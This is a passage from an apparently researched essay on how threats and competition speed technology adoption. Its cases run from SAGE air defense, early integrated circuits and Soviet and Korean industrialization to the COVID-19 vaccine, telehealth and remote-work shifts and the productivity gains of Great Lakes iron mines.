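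Clear feedback has little effect unless it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Sims's excellent evidence achieved little until Roosevelt read his letter. A senior sponsor may also matter because success at lower levels can hide the need for wider change. Griffin cites research suggesting that soldiers who improvise well in the field can reduce the pressure on their army to learn. A hospital could similarly put off reorganizing because its doctors get by with private chatbots.

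Armed forces also adopt a new method more readily when it serves a job they already value. Long-range fighters let the bomber generals keep bombing, so accepting them was easier than admitting that the whole campaign might be a mistake. This agrees with Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

Even the reluctant services changed quickly compared with factories switching to electricity. The Admiralty accepted convoys in three months, and Mustangs were escorting bombers six months after the Kiel raid, while the peacetime gunnery reform took about five years. But these changes were fairly narrow, and most of the people involved kept their roles. An armed force under threat might therefore adopt a tool like Project Maven quickly and still resist a drone like the X-47B.

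## State programs under threat short of war: Cold War computing and forced industrialization

The convoy and bomber reforms happened during wars, when commanders could count their losses every week. Most rivalries between states today, including the one between the United States and China, are not wars. A government in a long peacetime rivalry has more time to prepare, but it rarely finds out whether its preparations would work. The Cold War is the closest precedent in computing. Several countries have also industrialized quickly because they feared stronger ones.

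### An air-defense system built around a computer

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Soon afterwards, George Valley, an MIT physicist, visited an American radar station and found unsuitable equipment left over from the Second World War. He wrote to the Air Force's scientific advisers, and by January 1950 he was leading an air defense committee that met every week. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory for the Air Force to carry out the committee's plan. This account comes from the laboratory's own history of the project.

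Valley's committee realized that a bomber could avoid the existing radars by flying low. A dense network of radars could catch it, but someone would have to combine all their reports quickly enough to direct fighters to the bomber. Valley wanted a computer that could do this in real time. The manufacturers he called dismissed him as a crackpot.

MIT already had a suitable machine, the Whirlwind computer. Jay Forrester's group had begun building it for a flight simulator, and its sponsor was about to abandon it. Without the Soviet bomb, the project might have run out of money. In September 1950, a radar outside Boston sent data to Whirlwind over a telephone line, and the track of a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's screen.

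Whirlwind's memory failed about every two hours. Forrester had been developing a replacement, core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic rings. After his group installed it in August 1953, failures came about two weeks apart and the computer ran twice as fast. A trial system on Cape Cod was ready the next month. The Air Force then flew mock attacks on Boston for several years. In one early series, only 24 of the 62 fighters sent up against 50 attacking aircraft made an interception. By 1957 the system could guide fighters to nearly every attacker if there weren't too many at once. These tests were much more realistic than the Navy's prewar tests of its torpedo, although they didn't involve real attacks on the radars.

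The finished system was called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. IBM built its computers, each of which weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes. The first center opened in New Jersey in July 1958, almost nine years after the Soviet test, and the whole network was running by 1963. SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project. IBM puts the cost at about $8 billion, and the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) gives the same figure in 1964 dollars, which would be more than $80 billion today.

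The Air Force also planned early for the people who would use SAGE. In 1955 its Air Defense Command and the laboratory issued a 300-page plan that set out the staff, the equipment and how they would work together. The command existed to provide air defense, so SAGE gave it a better way to do work it already valued. A hospital that buys an AI system rarely has three years to redesign its work before the system arrives.

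But the threat changed faster than the Air Force could build SAGE. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the first SAGE center had opened. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by 1963 missiles had replaced aircraft as the main danger, and SAGE could not stop missiles. The system still had some value because the Soviet Union kept its bombers, and parts of it stayed in service until January 1984. The fear of attack that had been enough to start the program did not make it easy to redirect.

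### The first customers for integrated circuits

SAGE gave civilian computing technology and trained people. It brought in 80 percent of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. IBM put core memory into a commercial computer in 1955, and later used what it had learned from SAGE to build Sabre, an airline reservation system. RAND, a research institute, assembled about a thousand people to help program SAGE and then spun them off as a separate company.

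The armed forces played an even larger part in the early market for integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, writes that the American military actively promoted better electronics because it saw them as essential to survival. But Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, reports that none of the services' own programs to shrink electronics had been pursuing Kilby's approach.

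The government's main contribution was to buy the circuits when private companies wouldn't. IBM, then the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new family of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Slomovic gives these figures for the whole American market:

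| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

*Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) uses a different data series, which puts the government's share at 55 percent in 1965 but shows a similar decline.

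The early orders mattered because manufacturers learned by producing. Mowery cites an estimate that costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time a company's total past output doubled. If costs fell by 25 percent per doubling, a circuit that cost $25 to make would cost about $1.40 after ten doublings, when total output had grown roughly a thousandfold. Military buyers paid the high early prices, and commercial buyers came in once prices had dropped.

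The armed forces also spread the knowledge among firms. They bought from new firms with no record as military suppliers, and they required each supplier to arrange a second source, which meant sharing its designs with a competitor. Mowery contrasts this with Western Europe, where defense ministries mostly bought from established contractors.

The time this saved is harder to estimate. Slomovic points out that companies may have looked for commercial uses because the military had already paid for the capability, so the military and commercial markets are hard to separate. She raises this point against the view, which she finds tempting, that the industry would have emerged anyway and the government brought it forward by a few years at best.

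Whatever time the government saved at the start, computers took a long time to change ordinary work. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993) reports that about a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, 26 years after the first SAGE center opened. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow quipped that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The Soviet threat lasted through nearly all of this period, but it gave civilian firms such as insurance companies no reason to reorganize their office work.

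### False warnings of nuclear war

By the late 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command, or NORAD, was using newer computers to warn of missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 the computers indicated that a large Soviet attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed the attack. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system.

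The computers gave false warnings again on 3 and 6 June 1980. A White House memo of 6 June, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines. In 1985 GAO blamed the false warnings of this period on a faulty chip worth 46 cents and on lax test procedures. The repairs cost over $16 million.

The evidence that haste in the arms race caused these failures is weak. GAO had warned the Air Force of serious problems and recommended redesigning the major systems, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. This looks more like bureaucratic stubbornness than a rush to beat the Soviet Union. In 1985, GAO found that false warnings had still not stopped.

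Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that the automated system might occasionally mislead them. Time magazine reports his assurance that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. GAO was less confident, and testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the November alarm, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

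People caught each of these errors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human approval of AI decisions to become a rubber stamp, but NORAD's officers could check the computers against satellites and radars, and warnings this serious were rare. An analyst who approves a hundred AI-generated targets a day has no such independent check, and the approvals are routine.

### The network the Soviet Union didn't build

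The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry, and its armed forces built computer networks for air and missile defense but did not share them. Mowery reports that the American military, unlike the Soviet and British militaries, tried from the beginning to spread technical information about computers, apparently because it thought it would need a large civilian industry.

Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) describes Soviet scientists' attempts to build a civilian computer network. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel, proposed letting economic planners use military computers when they were idle. He lost his post and his membership in the Communist Party. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, then worked for two decades on a national network called OGAS. It was meant to link a center in Moscow with about 200 regional centers and up to 20,000 local ones, so planners could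 see what factories were producing.

The Politburo considered the plan in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, partly because a rival agency would have gained control of the network. The Politburo agreed to computerize individual factories but didn't fund the links between them. Many managers were probably relieved, since accurate data would have exposed the false figures they sent to Moscow.

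Soviet computers were also less reliable than American ones, and a national network might not have made central planning work, so it would be unfair to blame everything on one minister. But Glushkov's plan reached the Politburo, and rivalry with America wasn't enough to make ministries give up power to each other. The United States, meanwhile, paid universities to join a Defense Department computer network and let researchers find uses for it.

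### Stalin's factories

Four decades earlier, the Soviet government had been much more willing to override its managers. Joseph Stalin said in 1931 that the country was "fifty or a hundred years behind" the advanced countries and had to catch up within ten years or go under. Under the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, the state put a large share of national income into steel, machinery and power. It forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machines.

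Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tons in 1928 to nearly 18 million in 1937. By most Western estimates, the economy grew by about 5 percent a year between 1928 and 1940. But grain seizures and collectivization contributed to a famine that killed between 5 and 9 million people in 1932 and 1933, mainly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. The state also sent millions of people to labor camps and remote settlements.

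Like Willow Run, the new factories had trouble absorbing new technology. A giant tractor plant in Stalingrad, designed by American engineers, opened in June 1930. The government expected the plant to produce 2,000 tractors that summer, but it produced 43. Many of the workers had come straight from villages and had never used a machine tool. The plant took nearly two years to reach its planned rate of production.

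Economists disagree about whether the five-year plans made the Soviet Union richer than it would otherwise have been. Robert Allen (2003) argues in *Farm to Factory* that they did. Russia had many more farm workers than its farms needed, so moving them into factories raised output, even if the factories were inefficient. State enterprises hired people whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. Allen thinks collectivization added little to this growth, so the government could have built most of the industry without the famine.

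Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski (2013) reach a much less favorable conclusion in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* Their model has two sectors, agriculture and everything else, and extends the trends of 1885 to 1913 as if the tsarist economy had continued. Compared with that path, Stalin's policies left Soviet citizens worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by about 16 percent afterwards. Someone who lived through the whole period from 1928 was about 1 percent worse off, not counting the repression.

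The main disagreement is over how Russia would have developed without Stalin. Allen thinks tsarist growth depended on a grain boom that was about to end, and he compares the Soviet Union with other poor countries, most of which did worse. Cheremukhin and his coauthors assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Nobody can check either assumption, but both accounts count against the view that the human suffering was necessary. A threatened government may also care more about tanks than consumption, and the Soviet Union did outproduce Germany in tanks during the war. That supports building tank factories, but a government can build them without starving the countryside.

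### South Korea's drive into heavy industry

South Korea began its push into heavy industry in 1973 because President Park Chung-hee wanted the country to be able to make its own weapons. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in 1968, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its 62,000 soldiers from South Korea. Park's government chose six industries to develop: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and chemicals. State-controlled banks lent to favored firms at interest rates below inflation, and the firms also received tax breaks and protection from imports.

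Park expected these firms to export, so he didn't fully shield them from foreign competition. Unlike Soviet planners, his officials could tell from export sales which firms were learning, because foreign customers had no reason to buy bad steel or unseaworthy ships.

In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Nathan Lane (2025) compared the chosen industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing. The chosen industries had not been growing faster than the rest before 1973, but they grew much faster afterwards. Their advantage lasted after Park's assassination in 1979, when the government withdrew much of the support. Industries that bought steel and chemicals from the chosen ones also benefited. Because Park acted largely for military reasons, he is less likely to have simply chosen industries that were about to boom.

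Lane's comparison can't show how much the drive helped the whole country. A bank that lent cheaply to a steel company had less to lend to a shirt factory, so part of the gap could reflect harm to the industries Park passed over. The economy grew by about 10 percent a year from 1973 to 1979, but it had been growing quickly before. In 1980 it shrank, prices rose by nearly 30 percent, and some of the new machinery plants stood largely idle. An oil shock and political turmoil also contributed.

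The drive restricted Koreans' freedom and sometimes damaged their health. Park had suspended the constitution and dissolved the legislature in 1972, and his government suppressed unions and tortured opponents. Factory employees commonly worked more than 50 hours a week. But South Korea suffered nothing comparable to the Soviet famine, which suggests that extreme violence was not what made Stalin's program fast.

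### Why Japan absorbed Western technology and China didn't

Japan came under threat in 1853, when the United States sent four warships into Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. Western powers then imposed treaties that limited Japan's tariffs, and their navies shelled two of its coastal towns in the 1860s. After reformers took power in 1868, the Meiji government introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, hired foreign engineers, and built model factories, most of which it later sold.

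The Meiji government also made technical knowledge available in Japanese. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein argue that this was essential. An engineer could not read about a steam boiler in Japanese until someone invented words for its parts. In 1856 the previous government had opened an institute to translate Western books, and the Meiji reformers greatly expanded this work with dictionaries, manuals and textbooks.

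Juhász and her coauthors counted technical books in many languages and worked out which industries stood to gain most from British patents. Economies worldwide shifted toward those industries only where people had access to this written knowledge. Japan's shift began only after it had about as many technical books in Japanese as Germany had in its own language in 1870, a level Japan reached roughly three decades after the warships arrived. Schools and transport were improving at the same time, so translation was probably not the only cause, but the worldwide comparison makes its role hard to dismiss.

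According to Angus Maddison's estimates, Japanese income per person nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913, growing about 1.5 percent a year. This was fast for the time but much slower than Korea's growth a century later. Peasants paid for much of the early program through a heavy land tax, and some rioted against it and against conscription. Young women in textile mills worked shifts of 12 hours or more, and many caught tuberculosis. Japan also used its new strength to conquer Taiwan and Korea.

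China had at least as much reason for alarm. It lost wars to Britain in 1842 and to Britain and France in 1860, when their troops occupied Beijing. A rebellion that ended in 1864 killed perhaps 20 million people. Senior Qing officials responded with a program called Self-Strengthening, which built arsenals, shipyards and telegraph lines. An arsenal in Shanghai had a translation department, but it published only about 160 works in four decades.

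Provincial governors ran most of these projects and guarded them from one another. When the French destroyed China's southern fleet at Fuzhou in 1884, the other regional fleets gave it little help. A decade later the northern fleet fought Japan mostly alone and lost. Until 1905 the main route to high office was an examination in the Confucian classics, so an ambitious young man had little reason to study engineering. Rosen's argument about promotion in armies applies here too.

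China's first large modern steelworks, at Hanyang, began production in 1894 with equipment that didn't suit the local ore, and its rails were brittle. The managers took more than a decade to replace the equipment. Japan's first, at Yawata, opened in 1901 and soon had to shut down because its furnace didn't suit the local coke. Engineers had it working properly by 1904. Japan made a similar mistake but had more people who could work out what was wrong. Income per person in China barely changed between 1870 and 1913.

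### Time to train people

Governments funded all of these programs out of fear, and they usually got a first working version of what they wanted within ten years. Output grew quickly in the chosen sectors where a government had real control over them. Engineers, technical books and cooperation between rival offices took longer to get, and the Qing and Soviet governments never got some of them.

Late industrializers could also copy what already worked elsewhere, as aircraft makers did when they borrowed the assembly line. Korean managers visited Japanese steelworks, and Soviet officials bought entire factory designs from Americans. SAGE's designers had to invent much more, which helps explain why the United States, though richer, took nine years to open the first SAGE center. A hospital reorganizing around AI today is closer to the position of SAGE's designers.

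A long rivalry has one advantage over a war, which is that it can last long enough for schools to train the people needed. Japan trained a generation of engineers between the arrival of the warships and the opening of Yawata. Whether a government uses the time this way is a political choice, and Ding worries that it will pay for breakthroughs instead. Even if it does train people, those who were children when the threat appeared will do much of the work.

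## What the COVID-19 emergency compressed and what it did not

The COVID-19 pandemic put institutions under pressure comparable to that of a war, but a virus, though it mutates, can't study its opponents or feed them false data. A hospital that found a better treatment also had every reason to share it. The pandemic is therefore a good test of which delays urgency can remove. Although vaccine makers and some governments did compete, the pandemic is a poorer test of how people act when they fear a rival will get ahead.

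### Working from home

Americans worked less than half a percent of paid days at home in 1965 and about 7 percent in 2019. The share reached 61.5 percent in the spring of 2020, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). The necessary tools already existed. Zoom, Dropbox and Slack had all appeared since 2000, and home broadband had spread from hardly anyone in 2000 to more than 70 percent of American adults by 2018.

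The main barriers to remote work were habit and the difficulty of changing alone. A law firm that sent its lawyers home in 2015 would have learned little if its clients still expected to meet in person. Lockdowns made suppliers, customers and competitors try remote work at the same time, which taught them things no firm could have learned by itself. Barrero and colleagues found that most American workers were pleasantly surprised by how productive they were at home, and that employers planned more remote days for workers who had this experience.

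People may overestimate their own productivity, but there is also experimental evidence. In 2024, Bloom and two coauthors reported a trial with about 1,600 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Those who could work at home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews were no worse.

Few companies tried remote work on a large scale in the 2010s, even though they were competing for staff and it could have cut their rent and turnover. This is evidence against the view that rivals quickly force each other to adopt whatever works. Lockdowns also made a firm's customers and suppliers change how they worked at the same time, which doesn't happen when an insurer's competitor buys an AI system.

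### Medicare and the video visit

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, paid for very little telehealth (care by video or telephone) before March 2020. It covered mainly established patients in rural areas or places short of health workers, and only certain kinds of providers. Even eligible patients usually had to go to a clinic for the call. The government then lifted these restrictions, let patients take calls at home, and paid for some visits by telephone alone.

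Telehealth use by Medicare patients rose 63-fold between 2019 and 2020, according to a federal report cited by TechTarget. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, found that 48 percent of patients who received any service in 2020 that Medicare would cover remotely had at least one telehealth service that year.

The barriers to telehealth were legal permission and payment. Doctors had computers, most patients had at least a telephone, and Medicare already had a list of services it would pay for remotely, including office visits and psychotherapy (KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*). Clinics also had to change little to offer video visits, since the doctor had much the same conversation on a screen. Competition between hospitals could not have produced the shift to telehealth, because no hospital could rewrite Medicare's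 rules.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

Before COVID-19, a new vaccine usually took more than ten years to develop. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* recounts that Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design by 13 January and injected its first volunteer 63 days after that.

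Both vaccines use mRNA, genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a viral protein. Researchers had worked on the method for decades. While studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus, they had also found that changing two of the spike protein's building blocks held it in the shape antibodies need to recognize. They could make the same change to the new virus's spike protein almost at once. The government also assembled its network of trial sites largely from existing ones, including some that ran HIV research.

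After that, most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. A company normally tests a vaccine for safety in a few dozen people (phase 1), then for immune response and side effects in a larger group (phase 2), then against a placebo in thousands (phase 3). It studies the results of each phase before paying for the next, and waits to manufacture at large scale until it is fairly sure the vaccine works. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review of the federal vaccine program of that name, describes how the companies overlapped these steps. One company spent three weeks on its phase 2 data instead of the usual six months. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, and every company that had reached phase 3 had begun it before finishing phase 1.

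Making doses before the trial results are in wastes money if the vaccine fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch costs $1 billion, the vaccine has a 60 percent chance of working, and starting early saves six months. The expected waste is 40 percent of $1 billion, or $400 million, which is about $67 million for each month saved. A company might refuse that bet, but $400 million was a small sum for a government that had just passed a relief law worth over $2 trillion. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six companies, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Pfizer paid for its own trials, but the government had promised it about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. Washington had removed the financial risk for wartime manufacturers in much the same way.

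The companies still ran the large trials. Pfizer's had over 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Eight people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). Such a trial has to wait until a certain number of volunteers are infected, which happened quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that autumn. A vaccine for a rarer disease would have taken longer to test, however much money the government spent.

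The large trials were worth keeping. CureVac, a German company outside the American program, tested another mRNA vaccine aimed at the same protein, and it was only 47 percent effective. New variants and a lower dose may help explain the result, but nobody could have predicted it from the vaccine's design.

The companies did give up some lesser precautions. At least half of them began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and one skipped the search for the lowest effective dose. The FDA authorized the first two vaccines after following volunteers for a median of two months, whereas a full license typically requires at least six. Most side effects appear within six weeks, but some are too rare to show up in any trial. Health officials learned from monitoring millions of people about blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines.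 A federal declaration also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, so injured patients had to rely on a limited government compensation fund.

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, takes the COVID-19 vaccines as proof that regulatory timelines are choices, and credits their speed to organization more than to any scientific discovery. This argument is fair when applied to the months companies used to spend waiting between trial phases. It is less convincing when applied to the science, since governments have funded HIV vaccine research for about four decades and there is still no vaccine.

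### Where the vaccine makers did compete

In March 2020, three scholars proposed going faster still by replacing phase 3 with a challenge trial, which deliberately infects vaccinated volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes the idea's appeal, which was that it could save months and thousands of lives, but no American vaccine was authorized that way.

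In August 2020, Russia approved Sputnik V, a vaccine named after the Soviet satellite, before phase 3 trials had begun and when researchers had tested it on only 76 people. A later trial suggested that it worked well, though outside scientists questioned the data. President Putin announced it as the world's first registered coronavirus vaccine, so the desire to beat other countries probably contributed to the decision.

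In September, the heads of nine Western drug companies promised not to seek approval without phase 3 evidence of safety and efficacy. They were competing for an enormous market, and President Trump was publicly hoping for a vaccine before the November election. But a bad vaccine from any of them could have frightened people away from all the others. This matches the models of AI races in which rivals slow down together when a disaster would hurt them all. The companies also knew that the FDA would demand the trials, so the promise added little to what they already had to do.

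Warp Speed fell short on production. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Supplies that had once arrived within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. BioCentury judged that the program's chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, had overestimated the doses that would be available in 2020 by a factor of about ten. State officials often didn't know how many doses they would get or when, which made it hard to organize vaccinations.

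### Unemployment offices and contact-tracing apps

State unemployment offices had urgency, money and legal permission, but they struggled for months. New claims rose from a little over 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. Many states ran their systems on decades-old mainframes, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Florida had a newer system, installed in 2013 for about $77 million, but it crashed repeatedly.

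Congress wanted to replace workers' lost wages. Officials warned that many states would need months to get their computers to calculate a different supplement for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about two thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The states also had to pay people quickly with weak identity checks, and GAO later estimated the fraud at between $100 billion and $135 billion. Congress could change the law in days during the emergency, but states still lacked staff who understood the software they had neglected for decades.

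Contact-tracing apps were new, and engineers built them quickly. The apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, then warned people if a contact tested positive. Apple and Google announced a shared system for this in April 2020 and released it in May. Australia had already launched its own app, which worked poorly on iPhones. More than 7 million people registered, but the app found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. The government shut it down in 2022, after spending about A$21 million on it.

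An app of this kind works only if both people in an encounter use it. If 28 percent of people use it and they mix at random, it covers about 8 percent of encounters (0.28 × 0.28). Users then have to get tested promptly, report the result and stay at home when warned. Roughly that share of people in England and Wales used an app linked to the national testing service in late 2020. Researchers at Oxford, whose group had advised on the app, estimated that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in about three months. The technology could help, but how much depended on tests, public trust and the number of cases, and Australia had few cases for its app to find.

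### Diagnostic models that learned the wrong thing

Researchers also rushed to build machine-learning tools to detect COVID-19 or predict which patients would get worse. A continually updated review led by Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, covered 232 of these models by early 2021. The reviewers considered none ready for clinical use but thought two were promising. Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge and colleagues reviewed tools that used chest X-rays and CT scans. They started with more than 2,200 papers from 2020, examined 62 in detail, and found no model fit for use with patients.

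The developers had little data and often didn't know where it came from. Some compared adults who had COVID-19 with a public collection of X-rays from children who did not, so a model could score well by recognizing children. Others combined public collections that contained the same images, and unknowingly tested their models on images used in training. The developers worked fast because they skipped the tests that would have exposed such errors. Vaccine developers had a network of trial sites and a regulator that required a trial, while anyone could publish a diagnostic model without either.

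These were small, specialized models, and their failure is weak evidence of what medical AI can do now. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, beginning in 2021. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and gave radiologists 44 percent fewer readings to do. The researchers then followed the women for two years to check that the program wasn't missing dangerous cancers, and published reassuring results in early 2026. This took about five years from the first enrollment, even though the tool fitted into an existing screening program.

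### What lasted

Remote work has lasted best. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounted for about 26 percent of paid days in July 2026, and equates the lasting increase with almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. The survey is online, so it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. Among people with graduate degrees, the share is still falling slowly, from 36 percent of days in 2023 to under 33 percent in 2026.

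Firms in the same industry chose different levels of remote work once they were free to. In 2022, 45 percent of Honda's American job postings for engineers offered some remote work, compared with 8 percent of Ford's and none of Tesla's. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home*, find that employees average 1.4 remote days a week under chief executives younger than 30 and 1.1 under those aged 60 or over. The gap is modest but consistent with the finding that younger manufacturers lost less when they adopted AI.

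Telehealth has fallen further from its peak. CMS reports that 23 percent of eligible Medicare patients used it in 2025, less than half the 2020 share, and that figure includes anyone who had even one telephone visit. Telehealth made up just under 6 percent of primary care visits in October 2025, according to an Epic Research analysis reported by Healthcare Dive. Congress has repeatedly extended the Medicare telehealth waivers, most recently until the end of 2027, but has not made them permanent, so a clinic that reorganizes around video visits risks losing Medicare payment for them.

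The vaccine program did not last. The Defense Department handed its share of the work to the health department at the start of 2022, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) warned that the health department had not dealt with the loss of specialized military staff. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes the program for being temporary and limited to one disease. In 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

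Moderna kept its technology and experience when it developed a vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus, but it did not match its emergency pace. It began testing the vaccine in people in the autumn of 2020, and the FDA approved it about 44 months later, in May 2024, compared with 22 months for full approval of its COVID-19 vaccine. Both were much faster than the old norm of ten years or more, although RSV researchers could draw on decades of earlier work.

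The unemployment offices had the clearest need for lasting repairs. Congress gave them $2 billion in 2021 to prevent fraud and modernize their systems, then took back half in 2023, when few people were out of work.

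## Whether market competition speeds adoption, by changing firms or by replacing them

A state unemployment office keeps its claimants however badly its computers work, but a company can lose its customers. The case for fast AI adoption depends heavily on this difference. Established firms (incumbents) may change because they are afraid of failing. If they don't change, they may shrink or close as newcomers (entrants) and better-run rivals take their customers. Replacing firms could avoid the need to reorganize them, which is the slowest part of the diffusion lag.

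### Why theory points both ways

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some power over prices were responsible for much technical progress. New products are expensive to develop, and a firm may never earn the money back if its rivals copy them immediately.

Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist also has less reason to innovate. Suppose it earns $60 million a year, and a new process would raise that to $100 million. The process is worth $40 million a year to the monopolist, but $100 million to an outsider who could use it to take over the whole market. The monopolist gains less because it would partly be replacing its own profits, which economists call the replacement effect.

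Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by changing one assumption. Arrow's monopolist keeps its $60 million if it does nothing. Suppose instead that an entrant will get the process if the monopolist doesn't, and that the two would then share the market, with the monopolist earning $30 million a year and the entrant $40 million. Getting the process first is worth $70 million a year to the monopolist (100 − 30) but only $40 million to the entrant, so the monopolist will outbid the entrant, a strategy called preemption.

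Gilbert and Newbery's argument is about patents, which only one firm can own, and it works less well for a tool that anyone can buy. An insurer that licenses a language model does not stop a start-up from licensing the same one.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argue in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that Schumpeter and Arrow could both be right. In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. In an invented example, a firm in the lead earns $10 million a year and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms each earn $5 million if competition between them is weak and $1 million if it is fierce.

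| Annual gain from innovating | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| A level firm takes the lead | $5 million | $9 million |
| A firm that is behind draws level | $5 million | $1 million |

Fierce competition encourages firms to innovate when their technology is level with their rivals', but discourages firms that are behind. When competition is weak, level firms seldom try to pull ahead, so most industries have no clear leader and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm has usually pulled ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the one behind. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U pattern in British firms' patents.

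These theories are mostly about inventing technology. Schumpeter's point applies less to adopters, who have to pay for equipment and training but don't need years of high profits to fund research. Firms that are behind can also catch up more easily if the leader's technology is for sale. But a firm that fell behind because it is bad at absorbing technology won't catch up just by buying more of it.

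### Iron mines that faced closure

Iron mining around the Great Lakes is the clearest case of competition changing incumbents. For nearly a century, steelmakers in the region bought their ore from nearby mines because ore from anywhere else cost too much to ship. Even in 1994, shipping a ton from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago, when the ore sold for about $38 in Europe. But after steel production in Europe and North America collapsed in the early 1980s, Brazilian ore became so cheap that, by one estimate, it would have cost over 20 percent less in Chicago than the local ore.

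*What Determines Productivity* (Schmitz 2005) studied how the local mines responded. Output per hour in Minnesota's main branch of the industry had shown little trend in the 1970s, but it was 55 percent above its 1980 level by 1984 and 122 percent above by 1987.

Schmitz ruled out the usual explanations. Closing the worst mines, which raises average productivity, never accounted for more than 7 percent of the gain. The industry had no major new technology, and its investment relative to output was at a record low. In Canada, where productivity also doubled, the workforce had become only slightly more skilled.

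Most of the gain came from changing the rules about who could do which job. Machine operators had not been allowed to make simple repairs, or even to help the repair workers. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job classifications and could do only the tasks assigned to their classification, so a machine with a trivial fault might stand idle until the right person had crossed the mine. Truck drivers changed shifts at a fixed meeting point, which could leave a truck idle for half an hour.

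The mining companies calculated that they could do without two repair workers for every five operators they allowed to set up and help repair their own machines. At the largest mine in Minnesota, repair workers fell from about half of all employees to a quarter. Total employment there also fell by half, while output returned to its pre-crisis level.

This was a large rise in absorption, since the mines got much more out of nearly the same equipment. It also lasted, with productivity in 1995 still more than twice its 1980 level, even though the mines had cut preventive maintenance at the start of the crisis, which can raise output per hour for a few years but lead to breakdowns later.

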